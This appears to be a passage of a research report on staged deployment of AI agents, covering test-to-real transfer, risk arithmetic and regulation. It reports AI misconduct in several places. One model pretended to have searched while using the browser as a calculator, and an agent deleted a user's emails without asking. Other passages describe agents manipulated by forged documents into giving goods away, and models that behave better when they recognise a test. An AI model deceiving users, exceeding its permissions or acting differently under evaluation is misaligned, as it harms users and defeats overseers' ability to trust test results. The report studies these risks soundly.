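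In late 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic also put a machine in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal, where reporters set out to exploit it. They persuaded the agent to cut its prices to zero, and it bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. A newer version added a chief-executive agent to supervise, but a reporter produced forged documents saying the board had suspended the chief executive's powers, and prices dropped to zero again. The newspaper reported a loss of more than $1,000.

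Both places were offices with a known group of customers, and the agent's job was nearly the same in each. The main difference was that the newsroom's customers tried harder to cheat. But the experiment was small, and it also involved different people and several changes to the software, so the two losses don't measure the effect of hostility precisely. The stakes were low by design, so discovering in the newsroom that the agent would accept forged documents did little harm.

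### Agents that skipped the stages

Some agents started on the open web. OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in January 2026, quickly became the fastest-growing project on the code-sharing site GitHub. It could check in for flights, deal with customer-service systems and manage its user's accounts, and it was not restricted to a list of approved parties. Hermes, another open-source agent, followed in March. According to Reid and colleagues, people who use such agents at home can approve them for themselves, without the risk and compliance checks that slow companies.

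OpenClaw's open release came first and a more controlled version followed, the reverse of how driverless taxis were deployed. Microsoft built a personal agent called Scout on OpenClaw's open-source code and added security and administrative controls for companies.

Consumer agents also affect companies that never meant to deploy in an open environment. Customers' agents have started to use customer-service systems that companies designed for people, so a company's support agent can end up negotiating refunds with unknown agents even though the company hasn't changed anything. Reid and colleagues, by contrast, say that an organisation enters a tier by choosing to operate there.

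### What the law requires

Software agents have no general equivalent of California's driverless permits, which apply only within a stated domain. The EU's AI Act, the US banking agencies' guidance and Singapore's framework don't license agents by environment.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to using an operational design domain. Many of its duties depend on a system's intended purpose, which is the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions. Providers state this in their instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A system that screens job applicants, for example, normally counts as high-risk whether it works in a closed company database or on the open web. Its provider must test it for its intended purpose and consider foreseeable misuse, and a company that deploys it must follow the instructions.

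A provider could write an operational design domain into an agent's intended purpose, which can include limits on where the agent works. But the provider chooses those limits, and the Act has no sequence of permits that leads from closed environments to open ones. It does set rules for testing some high-risk systems in real conditions before they go on sale. Such tests generally need an approved plan and the informed consent of the people involved, and can last up to six months, which the provider can extend once. Passing a test doesn't entitle the system to operate in a more open environment.

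US banks have less specific guidance. In April 2026, the federal banking agencies issued SR 26-2, which covers how banks should manage the risks of their models but excludes generative and agentic AI. Banks that use agents must still follow other laws, such as those on payments and money laundering. Hsu and colleagues argue that the exclusion makes it harder for regulators to compare agents across banks. They also warn that a serious incident could lead to crude rules if no common framework exists by then. They are proposing such a framework, but the guidance does leave the gap they describe.

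Singapore's framework is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. A company there can deploy an agent directly on the open web without going through IMDA's suggested stages or getting an authority to approve the environment first.

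## Does success in a closed environment predict success in an open one?

A company that deploys an agent in stages is relying on its results in one environment to hold in the next. Sometimes only the mix of tasks changes, and simple arithmetic can correct for the difference.

### Reweighting a failure rate

Suppose testers sort an agent's tasks into kinds. If kind i makes up a share fᵢ of the tasks, and the agent fails on a fraction rᵢ of them, its average failure rate is:

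R = f₁ × r₁ + f₂ × r₂ + … + fₙ × rₙ

A new environment changes the shares. If the agent still fails at the same rate on each kind, testers can put the new shares into the formula without running more tests. Wiesbrock points out that both testers in his example could have corrected their figures by using the true ratio of cats to dogs.

Take an invoice agent that fails on 1% of typed invoices and 10% of handwritten ones. The company's current suppliers type everything, but testers have tried the agent on enough handwritten invoices to know the second rate. The company then opens the agent to small traders, who write 5% of the invoices by hand:

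Before: 1.00 × 1% = 1%

After: 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%

The average failure rate rises by 45%, although the agent is no worse at either kind of invoice.

Reweighting can also change which agent is the better choice. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, cite error rates for agents that call software tools in response to requests in different languages:

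| | English requests | Chinese requests |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 13.5% | 28.5% |
| **Qwen3-Next-80B** | 5.5% | 46.5% |

The agents often understood the request and chose the right tool, but then filled in a value in Chinese where the software needed English. In an English-only test, the Qwen model looks much better. If x is the share of requests in Chinese, the two are equal when:

5.5 + 41x = 13.5 + 15x

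x = 8 ÷ 26 ≈ 0.31

Above about 31% Chinese, GPT-5 makes fewer errors. Both models are old, but the ranking of a newer pair could reverse in the same way.

### Situations missing from the tests

The formula needs a failure rate for every kind of task, and tests provide none for a kind that never came up. Suppose 2% of tasks in the open environment are of kinds that nobody tested, and the agent fails on 1% of the rest. If q is its unknown failure rate on the untested kinds:

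R = 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × q

Since q could be anything from 0 to 100%, R could be anywhere from 0.98% to 2.98%. Another million tests of familiar tasks would make the 1% estimate more precise but would barely narrow that range.

A kind of task that came up only a few times in testing is nearly as bad. If 3,000 tests included three credit notes and the agent handled all three correctly, the calculation behind the rule of three rules out only failure rates above 63% for credit notes. If credit notes grew to 5% of the work, they alone could add about three percentage points to the average failure rate.

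Companies often don't know how much their tests leave out. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) says there is no widely accepted standard for how much of an agent's behaviour a set of tests must cover, so developers rely on their own judgement. It also cites a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7–8% of tests dealt with matters such as security, speed and recovery from faults, which an open environment is likely to strain.

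A small live trial can at least estimate how common unseen kinds of task will be. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a method that divides the number of kinds that appeared exactly once by the total number of tasks. If 60 kinds appeared once each among 3,000 live tasks, roughly 60 ÷ 3,000 = 2% of future tasks will be of kinds that haven't appeared yet. The method doesn't estimate how often the agent will fail on those tasks.

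It also assumes that future tasks come from the same source as past ones. An attacker who finds a weakness will keep using it, as the reporters in Project Vend kept trying to get goods for free. The attacker then chooses the shares in the formula and can push the average towards the agent's worst failure rate.

### Close variants of an easy question

Even within one kind of task, models can succeed on one question and fail on a near copy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants.

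The best five models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. On average, they got every variant right on every repeated try in 85.8% of question families, so about one family in seven produced at least one error. A tester who tried one version of each question once would probably have missed most of these weak spots, whereas thousands of users would ask all the versions.

The 85.8% probably understates how consistent the models are on everyday questions, because the researchers kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries. They also tested single questions without tools, so the result doesn't measure how often agents fail. But 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so an agent that moves from a text database to websites it reads through screenshots would rely more on these models' least reliable skill.

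For work closer to an agent's, OpenAI reports that its GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). For a company that needs the right figure every time, this kind of score is more useful than average accuracy on single attempts.

### Sandboxed and live websites

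Reweighting assumes that an agent fails as often on a given kind of task in the open environment as in the closed one. Web agents seem like a good way to check this, because researchers test them on both copies of websites and live websites.

WebArena, an early sandbox, has 812 tasks on four web applications that researchers host themselves. *WebForge* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 completed 14.41% of the tasks and people completed 78.24%. Online-Mind2Web, from 2025, has 300 tasks on 136 popular live sites. In its first results, most commercial agents did worse than an academic agent from 2024, and even the best completed fewer than half of the hard tasks, according to *RunAgent SuperBrowser* (2026).

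Scores have risen since. In February 2026, *Avenir-Web* (2026) reported overall scores of 53.7% for its own agent and 58.3% for OpenAI's Operator. By August, the best score listed in *BrowserForge* (2026) was 78.7%, for an agent called Navigator. Avenir-Web's agent completed 74.1% of the easy tasks but only 30.3% of the hard ones.

In September, 新浪科技's *33%！Claude、GPT、Gemini 在真实网站上集体翻车，ClawBench 把 AI agent 打回原形* (2026) reported a 33% success rate for leading models on ClawBench, another set of everyday tasks on live sites. More capable models have come out since then, but models from the same period did far better on Online-Mind2Web. Two live-site benchmarks can therefore differ by some 45 points, depending on the tasks, the agents and the grading. A gap of that size between a sandbox score and a live score isn't necessarily due to the live site.

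Scores from live websites can also be unreliable. WebForge cites a finding that 12% of a sample of web tasks expired within a year, so an agent may fail because a shop has taken down the page. It also cites a study in which GPT-4o, as the judge, agreed with people only 68% of the time about what an agent had done.

Even within a sandbox, the score depends on what counts as success. One benchmark added company policies to WebArena's tasks. The agent completed 24.3% of the tasks, but only 15.0% while also following the policies, so more than a third of the apparent successes broke a rule. A company that measured only completion in its sandbox would not expect the violations it saw after deployment, though the live environment would have done little to cause them.

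### The same system in both places

A fair comparison gives the same system the same task in both environments. *LLM4LLM* (2026) does this for a piece of code that an AI agent had rewritten to run faster. The rewritten code ran much faster by itself but made the full program slower. In the isolated test, the code had to fetch its data from slow memory, and the agent had found a better way to do that. In the full program, the previous step had just produced the data, so it was already in fast memory and the agent's improvement was not needed.

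Robots show a similar gap. *VagueBench* (2026) measures how much worse they do when people leave out context from their instructions. The success rate fell by about 15 points in simulation, but by 40 points, from 50% to 10%, in a case study with a real robot. Real movements are imprecise and real surroundings change, so a robot that guessed slightly wrong was less likely to succeed anyway.

The most thorough study of this question for language models is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The team took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had a newer model write the next reply. Automated graders counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After the newer model's release, the same graders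 checked its real conversations. For GPT-5.4, the team finalized its forecasts before looking at the results.

Most forecasts over three releases were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts that had caused trouble before, cover only some of the categories. In those categories, the tests predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, hardly better than chance, compared with 92% for the simulation.

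The simulation still did no better overall than a much simpler forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model. It did better only in the categories that changed a lot. It also greatly underestimated "calculator hacking", which means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

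Williams and colleagues then looked for the source of the errors by having GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. Since the mix of conversations was now right, any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment, such as tools that responded differently. The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21, so correcting the mix of tasks would have fixed the smaller problem for these models.

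The study followed models from one version of ChatGPT to the next, which is a much smaller step than from a closed environment to an open one. The team left business customers and coding agents out of this part of the study, and warns that the results don't show what happens when a model gains new tools or abilities. Such a simulation also can't reveal much about rare disasters, because a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

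Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files and services outside the conversation. Connecting an unreleased model to the live systems could cause the damage testers are trying to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model imitate the tools' responses in sessions from OpenAI's own coding agents, using a copy of the code and records of earlier responses. A third model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. At first it mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time, but this rose to 49.5% when the second model had all the aids, about the rate expected from guessing.

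### Models that recognise a test

A model can also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. In a well-known early case in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its testers that it thought they were testing it (Nolan, 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’*).

Tests are usually easy to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real use. Many tests were recognisable from exam-style questions or requests to produce a file called "solution.py". The researchers' simulated conversations looked much more like real ones because everything before the last reply was real. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that models from several developers can tell tests from real use well above chance.

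Here is how that could distort a result, with invented numbers. A model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it believes a situation is real and in 0.1% when it suspects a test. It recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 5% of real situations for tests:

In testing: 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.19%

In use: 0.05 × 0.1% + 0.95 × 1% ≈ 0.96%

The real rate is five times the measured rate, and more of the same tests would only make the testers more confident in the wrong number.

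Evidence is mixed on how much models change their behaviour when they think they are being tested. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites work in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being tested, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study of open-weight models in which adding or removing such reasoning had small effects at most. And when the UK AI Security Institute replayed a scenario and told the model that its target was a real person, the model attacked as often as before. The effect probably varies by model and situation, so testers can't apply a standard correction.

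Developers also can't rely on what a model writes to tell whether it recognizes a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often Beam mentions being tested in evaluations and in real use, but warns that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) supports this warning with its finding that a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts using the internal activity of each of six models. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often wrote that it was being tested.

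Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, seems to be growing. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found signs of it in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. In November 2026, OpenAI said in the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, its published account of the model's safety tests, that the new model showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and concludes that, unless OpenAI changes course, people should assume that later versions always know when they are being tested. His conclusion goes further than the card does, but a clean result from a recognisable test is weaker evidence than it was two years ago. An update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

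### Why general models may cope better

Many older systems failed when they left the sandbox, but today's agents do not necessarily do so. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) describes a narrow agent that learned one task in a simulator and scored about 11.6 there, but below 0.03 on the real equipment. An agent like that has learned only from its simulator, while a general model has learned about much of the world from text. That text therefore covers many situations that are new to the model's testers.

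Some direct evidence supports this. In *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (2026), agents studied data from one set of machines and wrote programs to monitor the condition of machines they had never seen. Over 24 datasets, the leading agents beat standard automated methods on average, though on some datasets the best published method beat the strongest agent. *LUDIUS* (2026) tested models in simulated encounters between robots and people, with stated social norms. When researchers reversed the norms, the models still passed 56 of the 57 episodes they had passed before, so they were evidently following the stated norms and not just their habits.

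GPT-6 Astra also did extremely well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own supporting software but 62.7% with the neutral software the benchmark provides, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. So a model can adapt very well to a new environment and still lose more than a third of its score when its supporting software changes. A test result therefore describes the whole deployment, not just the model, as Hsu and colleagues assume in their profiles for bank agents.

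A more capable agent fails less often in new situations, but testers can't infer its failure rate from its general ability. A company could move a capable agent to the open web and find that it works well, even though its sandbox tests gave no good reason to expect that. To learn something about unfamiliar situations in advance, testers can keep some situations out of training and use them only for testing. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra's resistance to manipulation, half of the prompts in the fixed tests came from an attacker model that was not used to generate the training data. GPT-6 Astra did well on these tests, which suggests that its defences extend beyond the attacks it trained on. Real attackers may still think of something that neither this attacker model nor the one used for training would.

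### Which evidence carries over

A limited live trial gives a model real tasks and tools, and few signs that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company now moves its models from sandboxed research to use by its own employees and then to public release, with a safety review before each move. In the research stage, OpenAI relies heavily on the sandbox to prevent harm, so a clean record from that stage is partly due to a safeguard that the later stages lack. Employee use is closer to public use, but OpenAI's employees are not typical users and have little reason to attack their own systems.

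Imperfectly matched data can still be useful. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT conversations. An outsider with old public data could therefore get a rough idea of how a new chatbot would behave, though nobody has shown that this works for agents.

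Test results carry over to open environments best for limits that software enforces, because a test of an agent's credentials holds for any mix of tasks until someone changes the agent's access. Evidence of failure also carries over better than evidence of success. An agent that leaks a password in a sandbox has shown that it can do so, even if it suspected a test, while an agent that didn't leak one may simply not have received an email that would cause it to.

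Comparisons between two versions of an agent are probably more reliable than absolute success rates, since errors in the simulated environment can affect both versions alike. Separate rates for each kind of task are more useful than an average, because a company can reweight them when the agent moves to an environment with a different mix of tasks. If the company has kept only the average, it will have to run its tests again.

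## Does a more open environment mean more risk?

Even if test results carried over perfectly from one environment to the next, a company would still have to decide where to start. Staged deployment usually starts in the most closed environment available. The argument for this has three premises:

1. People can list the situations that arise in a closed environment and test the agent on them.
2. If the agent fails there, the harm stays inside.
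3. What people learn there makes the agent safer in the next, more open environment.

Another reason not to move outwards too soon, according to Reid and colleagues, is that the deploying organisation has less control at each successive tier.

### Listing, containing and learning

The possible events in a closed environment are easier to list because strangers don't keep adding new ones, but the agent itself can still do something new. *Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) discusses open-ended agents, which keep generating new behaviour instead of pursuing one fixed task. "Open-ended" here describes the agent, not the place where it works. Such an agent can pass a safety assessment and later do something riskier than anything the assessors saw.

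They cite an OpenClaw agent that was working through its user's inbox. When its working memory filled up, the software discarded an earlier instruction to ask before acting, and the agent began deleting emails. The user couldn't stop it remotely. No attacker was involved, and a tester who had read every email beforehand would not have predicted the failure.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) suggest in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that agents in fully contained or simulated environments may need only basic controls, because any harm is generally limited to that environment. This is true of a simulation that someone can reset, as with the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which could do nothing worse than lose a game.

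An environment that blocks outside inputs can still let an agent's actions cause harm outside it. A chemical plant's network may accept no outside messages, but if an agent on it opens the wrong valve, gas can drift over the nearest town. People also often close off environments because their contents are dangerous or valuable, so a mistake on a sealed network may do more harm than one on a public website.

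OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case where learning from a limited deployment worked. The company gave some employees a model that could work by itself for very long periods, and they saw failures that its evaluations had missed. It paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions instead of one action at a time. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the old situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the ones they missed were minor. It then restored limited access.

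This supports gradual release, but the lessons came from real work, which was a more open setting than the earlier evaluations. Developers can't learn much from a closed environment about situations it doesn't contain. Waymo's cars drove millions of freeway miles before its public launch, but they still drove into construction zones afterward.

### What risk consists of

Risk depends on how often an agent fails, how bad each failure is, whether anyone can undo the damage, and whether anyone notices in time. A rough formula for damage that builds up over time is:

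expected loss per year = failures per year × damage per hour × hours until someone stops it × share that nobody can undo

A more open environment adds risk mostly by causing more failures, because strangers make unusual requests and attack the agent. It can also make damage harder to undo when the agent has made a deal with a stranger. The damage per hour depends mainly on what the agent is allowed to do.

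Suppose an invoice agent starts paying a fraudster $2,000 per working hour, and the bank can recover half. If nobody notices until the end of the month, after 160 working hours, the company loses $160,000. If someone stops the agent after an hour, the company loses $1,000, even though the environment is just as open.

When OpenAI monitors its own research, it aims to clear or pause the most worrying activity within roughly an hour. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company tries to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert is one of the most serious, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity.

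### Four deployments in two orders

This section compares four agents. A research agent reads the public web but can't change anything and has no private data. A shopping agent buys things online with a prepaid card that holds $50. An invoice agent pays one firm's suppliers about $1 million a month. The last agent has full rights on the closed network of a chemical plant. The ranks and losses below are illustrative.

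| | Openness | Worst loss | Can anyone undo it? | Who would notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Research agent** | 1st | 4th: a misleading report | Usually, if nobody has acted on it | A reader who checks the sources |
| **Shopping agent** | 2nd | 3rd: $50 | Often, with a refund | The cardholder, within days |
| **Invoice agent** | 3rd | 2nd: about $1 million | Partly, if the bank acts quickly | An unpaid supplier, perhaps after a month |
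| **Plant agent** | 4th | 1st: many deaths | No | The plant's operators, perhaps too late |

The two orders are exact opposites. A company that staged these deployments by openness alone would start with the chemical plant.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme gives the same answer at the extremes. They score an agent's efficacy, meaning its power to affect the world, from 0 to 5. An agent that only observes scores 0 in any environment. Any other agent in effect gets 1 to 3 points for how much it can change, plus 0 to 2 for the kind of environment: 0 for a simulation, 1 for an environment where it acts through people, and 2 for the physical world. An agent that fully controls critical infrastructure scores 5. The two agents that spend money are harder to place, because an electronic payment needs no human intermediary but isn't quite a physical action.

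Could the plant agent make up for its worst loss by failing very rarely? Suppose the shopping agent wastes its $50 in one month out of ten, which comes to $60 a year, and a plant accident would cost $1 billion:

$1,000,000,000 ÷ $60 ≈ 17 million years

The plant agent's expected loss would be that low only if it caused an accident no more than once in 17 million years. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 50 million years of operation without an accident. Testing can't provide that evidence, so the plant's owner would have to restrict the agent's permissions or install separate shut-off equipment that the agent can't control.

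The ranking also depends on how many copies are running. If a million people use the shopping agent and one flaw empties every card, the total loss is $50 million, far more than the invoice agent could lose. The research agent ranks last only because it has no private data. Hsu and colleagues treat reading as the least consequential class of action, but their scale excludes data theft. If the research agent could also read its user's email, a malicious page might trick it into sending the contents to an attacker as part of a web address.

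These examples make the conflict look more clear-cut than it usually is. If permissions stay the same, a more open environment is normally riskier. An agent that pays only known suppliers is safer than one with the same spending limit that pays anyone who emails a bill.

### Companies' use of their own strongest models

AI companies usually have their own staff use their strongest models first. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), this stage typically lasts weeks or months before public release, and OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months. Only employees have access, so the environment is closed by the usual standard.

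The stakes can still be higher inside the company than after release. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that internal models often have fewer safeguards, and that some are designed to comply with any request. Employees may be able to change a model's instructions, let it edit the company's code or have it start training runs. If a company uses a model to help build the next one, mistakes inside the company can affect systems that the public later uses.

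Internal deployment is also less closed than it sounds. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI employees can give an internally deployed model wider access to the internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure. At this stage, the company therefore relies more on the model's alignment and on monitoring.

Keeping a model internal excludes malicious customers, limits the number of copies and lets the company withdraw the model quickly. But it also makes outsiders less likely to notice a problem. When a product is public, users, researchers and journalists can report what it does. Kwon and Casper contrast the secrecy of internal AI use with nuclear plants, which have government inspectors on site, and with drug trials, whose protocols regulators see beforehand.

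They also found that new laws only partly cover internal use. A US federal bill introduced in 2025 would have enforced its rules only once a company released a system. California's SB 53 does cover internal use and requires quarterly summaries of its risks, but regulators don't receive the test data behind them, and the law doesn't define key terms such as "extensively".

OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. This should help, although OpenAI still decides what access each assessor gets.

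The question is becoming more urgent as models improve. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports a debate at both companies about whether to keep future frontier models internal. Anthropic's spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20% expected a public release. The sample is small, but if these researchers are right, the most powerful agents may stay indefinitely in closed environments, which staging by openness would treat as the safest stage.

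At the opposite extreme, a developer can publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download and modify it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) argues that developers should set stricter thresholds before such a release because they can't reverse it or monitor what people do with the model. Openness is a serious risk factor here because the developer can no longer notice and correct mistakes. But the framework doesn't cover the risk of losing control of a model, because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes that risk worse than a proprietary release does.

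### Other ways to order deployments

Hsu and colleagues grade actions by how hard they are to undo. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) take a similar approach in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, which presents a framework from GovTech Singapore. They recommend stricter controls for systems with more capabilities, meaning actions that a system can carry out by itself, such as running code or making a purchase. They prefer this to grading individual tools because many tools do the same job and one tool can allow many actions.

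An ordering by action fits the four deployments well, but a single class can cover both a harmless move and a disastrous one, as it did in Richard and colleagues' military example. Counting capabilities can also mislead, because an agent with five harmless capabilities may be safer than one that can only move money.

More autonomy doesn't always mean more risk. SAE's driving levels are a familiar example of ordering systems by autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest periodic review for agents with little autonomy and continuous monitoring, with a way to override the agent, for highly autonomous ones. The reasoning is that a person who approves each step can prevent mistakes. But Hsu and colleagues point out that an agent with no one approving its actions may be safer than one that hands difficult cases to a person, if the first has a well-tested way to stop safely and the person has stopped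 paying attention.

OpenAI orders some of its safeguards by the capability of the model. In August 2026, it required its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and evaluations that involved tools, for any model at least as capable as one called Sol. When it determined that a stronger model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, it extended the monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools. Ordering safeguards by capability makes sense when a developer has to choose them before it knows every use. A model that is good at hacking is also more likely to find a way out of a closed environment, so the containment premise gets weaker as models improve. But a developer can't use capability alone to distinguish the research agent from the plant agent, because both could run on the same model.

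Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead describe each system on four dimensions at once. Besides autonomy and efficacy, they score the complexity of its goals and its generality, meaning the range of tasks it can do. Here are their scores for four systems, each on a scale from 0 to 5:

| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AlphaGo** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **ChatGPT-3.5** | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
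| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools** | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| **Waymo car** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

A profile like this explains more than a single score, but it often can't rank two systems. Claude scores at least as high as AlphaGo on every dimension, so it comes later in any ordering based on these scores. The Waymo car scores higher than Claude on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality. Three of the six possible pairs have a clear order. To rank the rest, somebody would have to decide how much generality matters compared with efficacy.

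Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use each dimension for a different decision rather than combining them into a total. Efficacy indicates how much harm a system could do, and autonomy indicates how closely people should supervise it. Tse and colleagues also use four dimensions for open-weight models: the deployment environment, who might misuse the model, what it can do and how well society could cope. They note that a change of environment can significantly alter a model's risk even if its abilities stay the same.

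### Teams of agents

All of these orderings can miss a risk that comes from dividing work among agents. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of nine running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Even a program that made no unnecessary treatments would have had to treat 27 patients:

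(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between saving patients and saving money. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, programs written by teams caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than those written by single agents, missing about 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was around 35 points with two other models, and 5 points or less with the two least capable. But on another task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. So a developer couldn't have predicted the gap from the model's capability or from its results on one task.

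Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each agent in a team had its own part of the program, and teams were less likely than single agents to test all of it or to fix the harm they found. Across models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. The difference shrank to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it. This explanation worked less well for the news task.

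Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the team's manager write down the safety requirements. The experiment used only Claude models. The teams' programs missed patients but also saved money, and the researchers count this trade-off as worse than the single agent's because they use the single agent's choice as their standard.

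*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different person but shared a resource. In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, while one Opus 5 agent that served everyone achieved 64%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

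The study measured how well the group performed, not safety in general, though one of its environments comes close to measuring safety. In a simulated clinic, agents had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients by moving routine appointments. Teams of Opus 5 agents succeeded for 70.5% of urgent patients, compared with 84.3% for a single agent that handled all the callers. Clearer instructions, such as to book the patient before ending the call, raised the teams' rate to 95.3%.

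Openness can't explain these gaps, because the teams and the single agents worked in the same environments. The nine agents writing the sepsis program shared one workspace with no outsiders, which is as closed as an agent deployment normally gets. Openness does affect which remedies are available. A clinic can replace its patients' separate agents with one coordinator or give all the agents the same instructions, but nobody has the authority to do that on the open web.

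### What caution costs

Extending an agent's time in a closed environment delays the benefits of using it in an open one. Suppose the invoice agent would save its company $20,000 a month. Three more months of testing would then cost $60,000 in lost savings. With a worst loss of $1 million, the extra testing pays for itself only if it reduces the chance of that loss by at least six percentage points. Even a short delay to the shopping agent could cost more than the $50 at stake, while a delay of years could be worthwhile for the plant agent.

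Delaying deployment also delays some safety benefits. By Waymo's own figures for San Francisco, there would be about six more injury crashes for every million miles that people drove there in place of its cars. Delaying an agent that catches fraud better than a tired clerk would create the same problem on a smaller scale.

Precautions also use resources directly. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. As of August 2026, the company had paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. Hsu and colleagues argue that banks are adopting agents more slowly than the technology warrants because regulators and customers have no easy way to assess them. Better evidence could shorten that delay without lowering the standard agents must meet.

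Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that gradual deployment provides the feedback needed for safety. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model supports this view, since the company found the failures only after employees started using it. A developer could not have perfected its tests before deployment, because doing so required information that only use could provide.

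Sheth and colleagues want researchers to address the risks of open-ended agents before large-scale deployment, partly because people can't list such agents' failures in advance. But the same fact supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because testers can't look for failures that nobody has thought of. Which side is right therefore depends largely on whether people can notice and recover from the first serious failure. With the shopping agent they almost certainly can, so a small trial on the open web is a reasonable way to learn. But if an agent has full rights at a chemical plant, its first serious failure might kill people.

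## What happens when the boundary around an agent does not hold?

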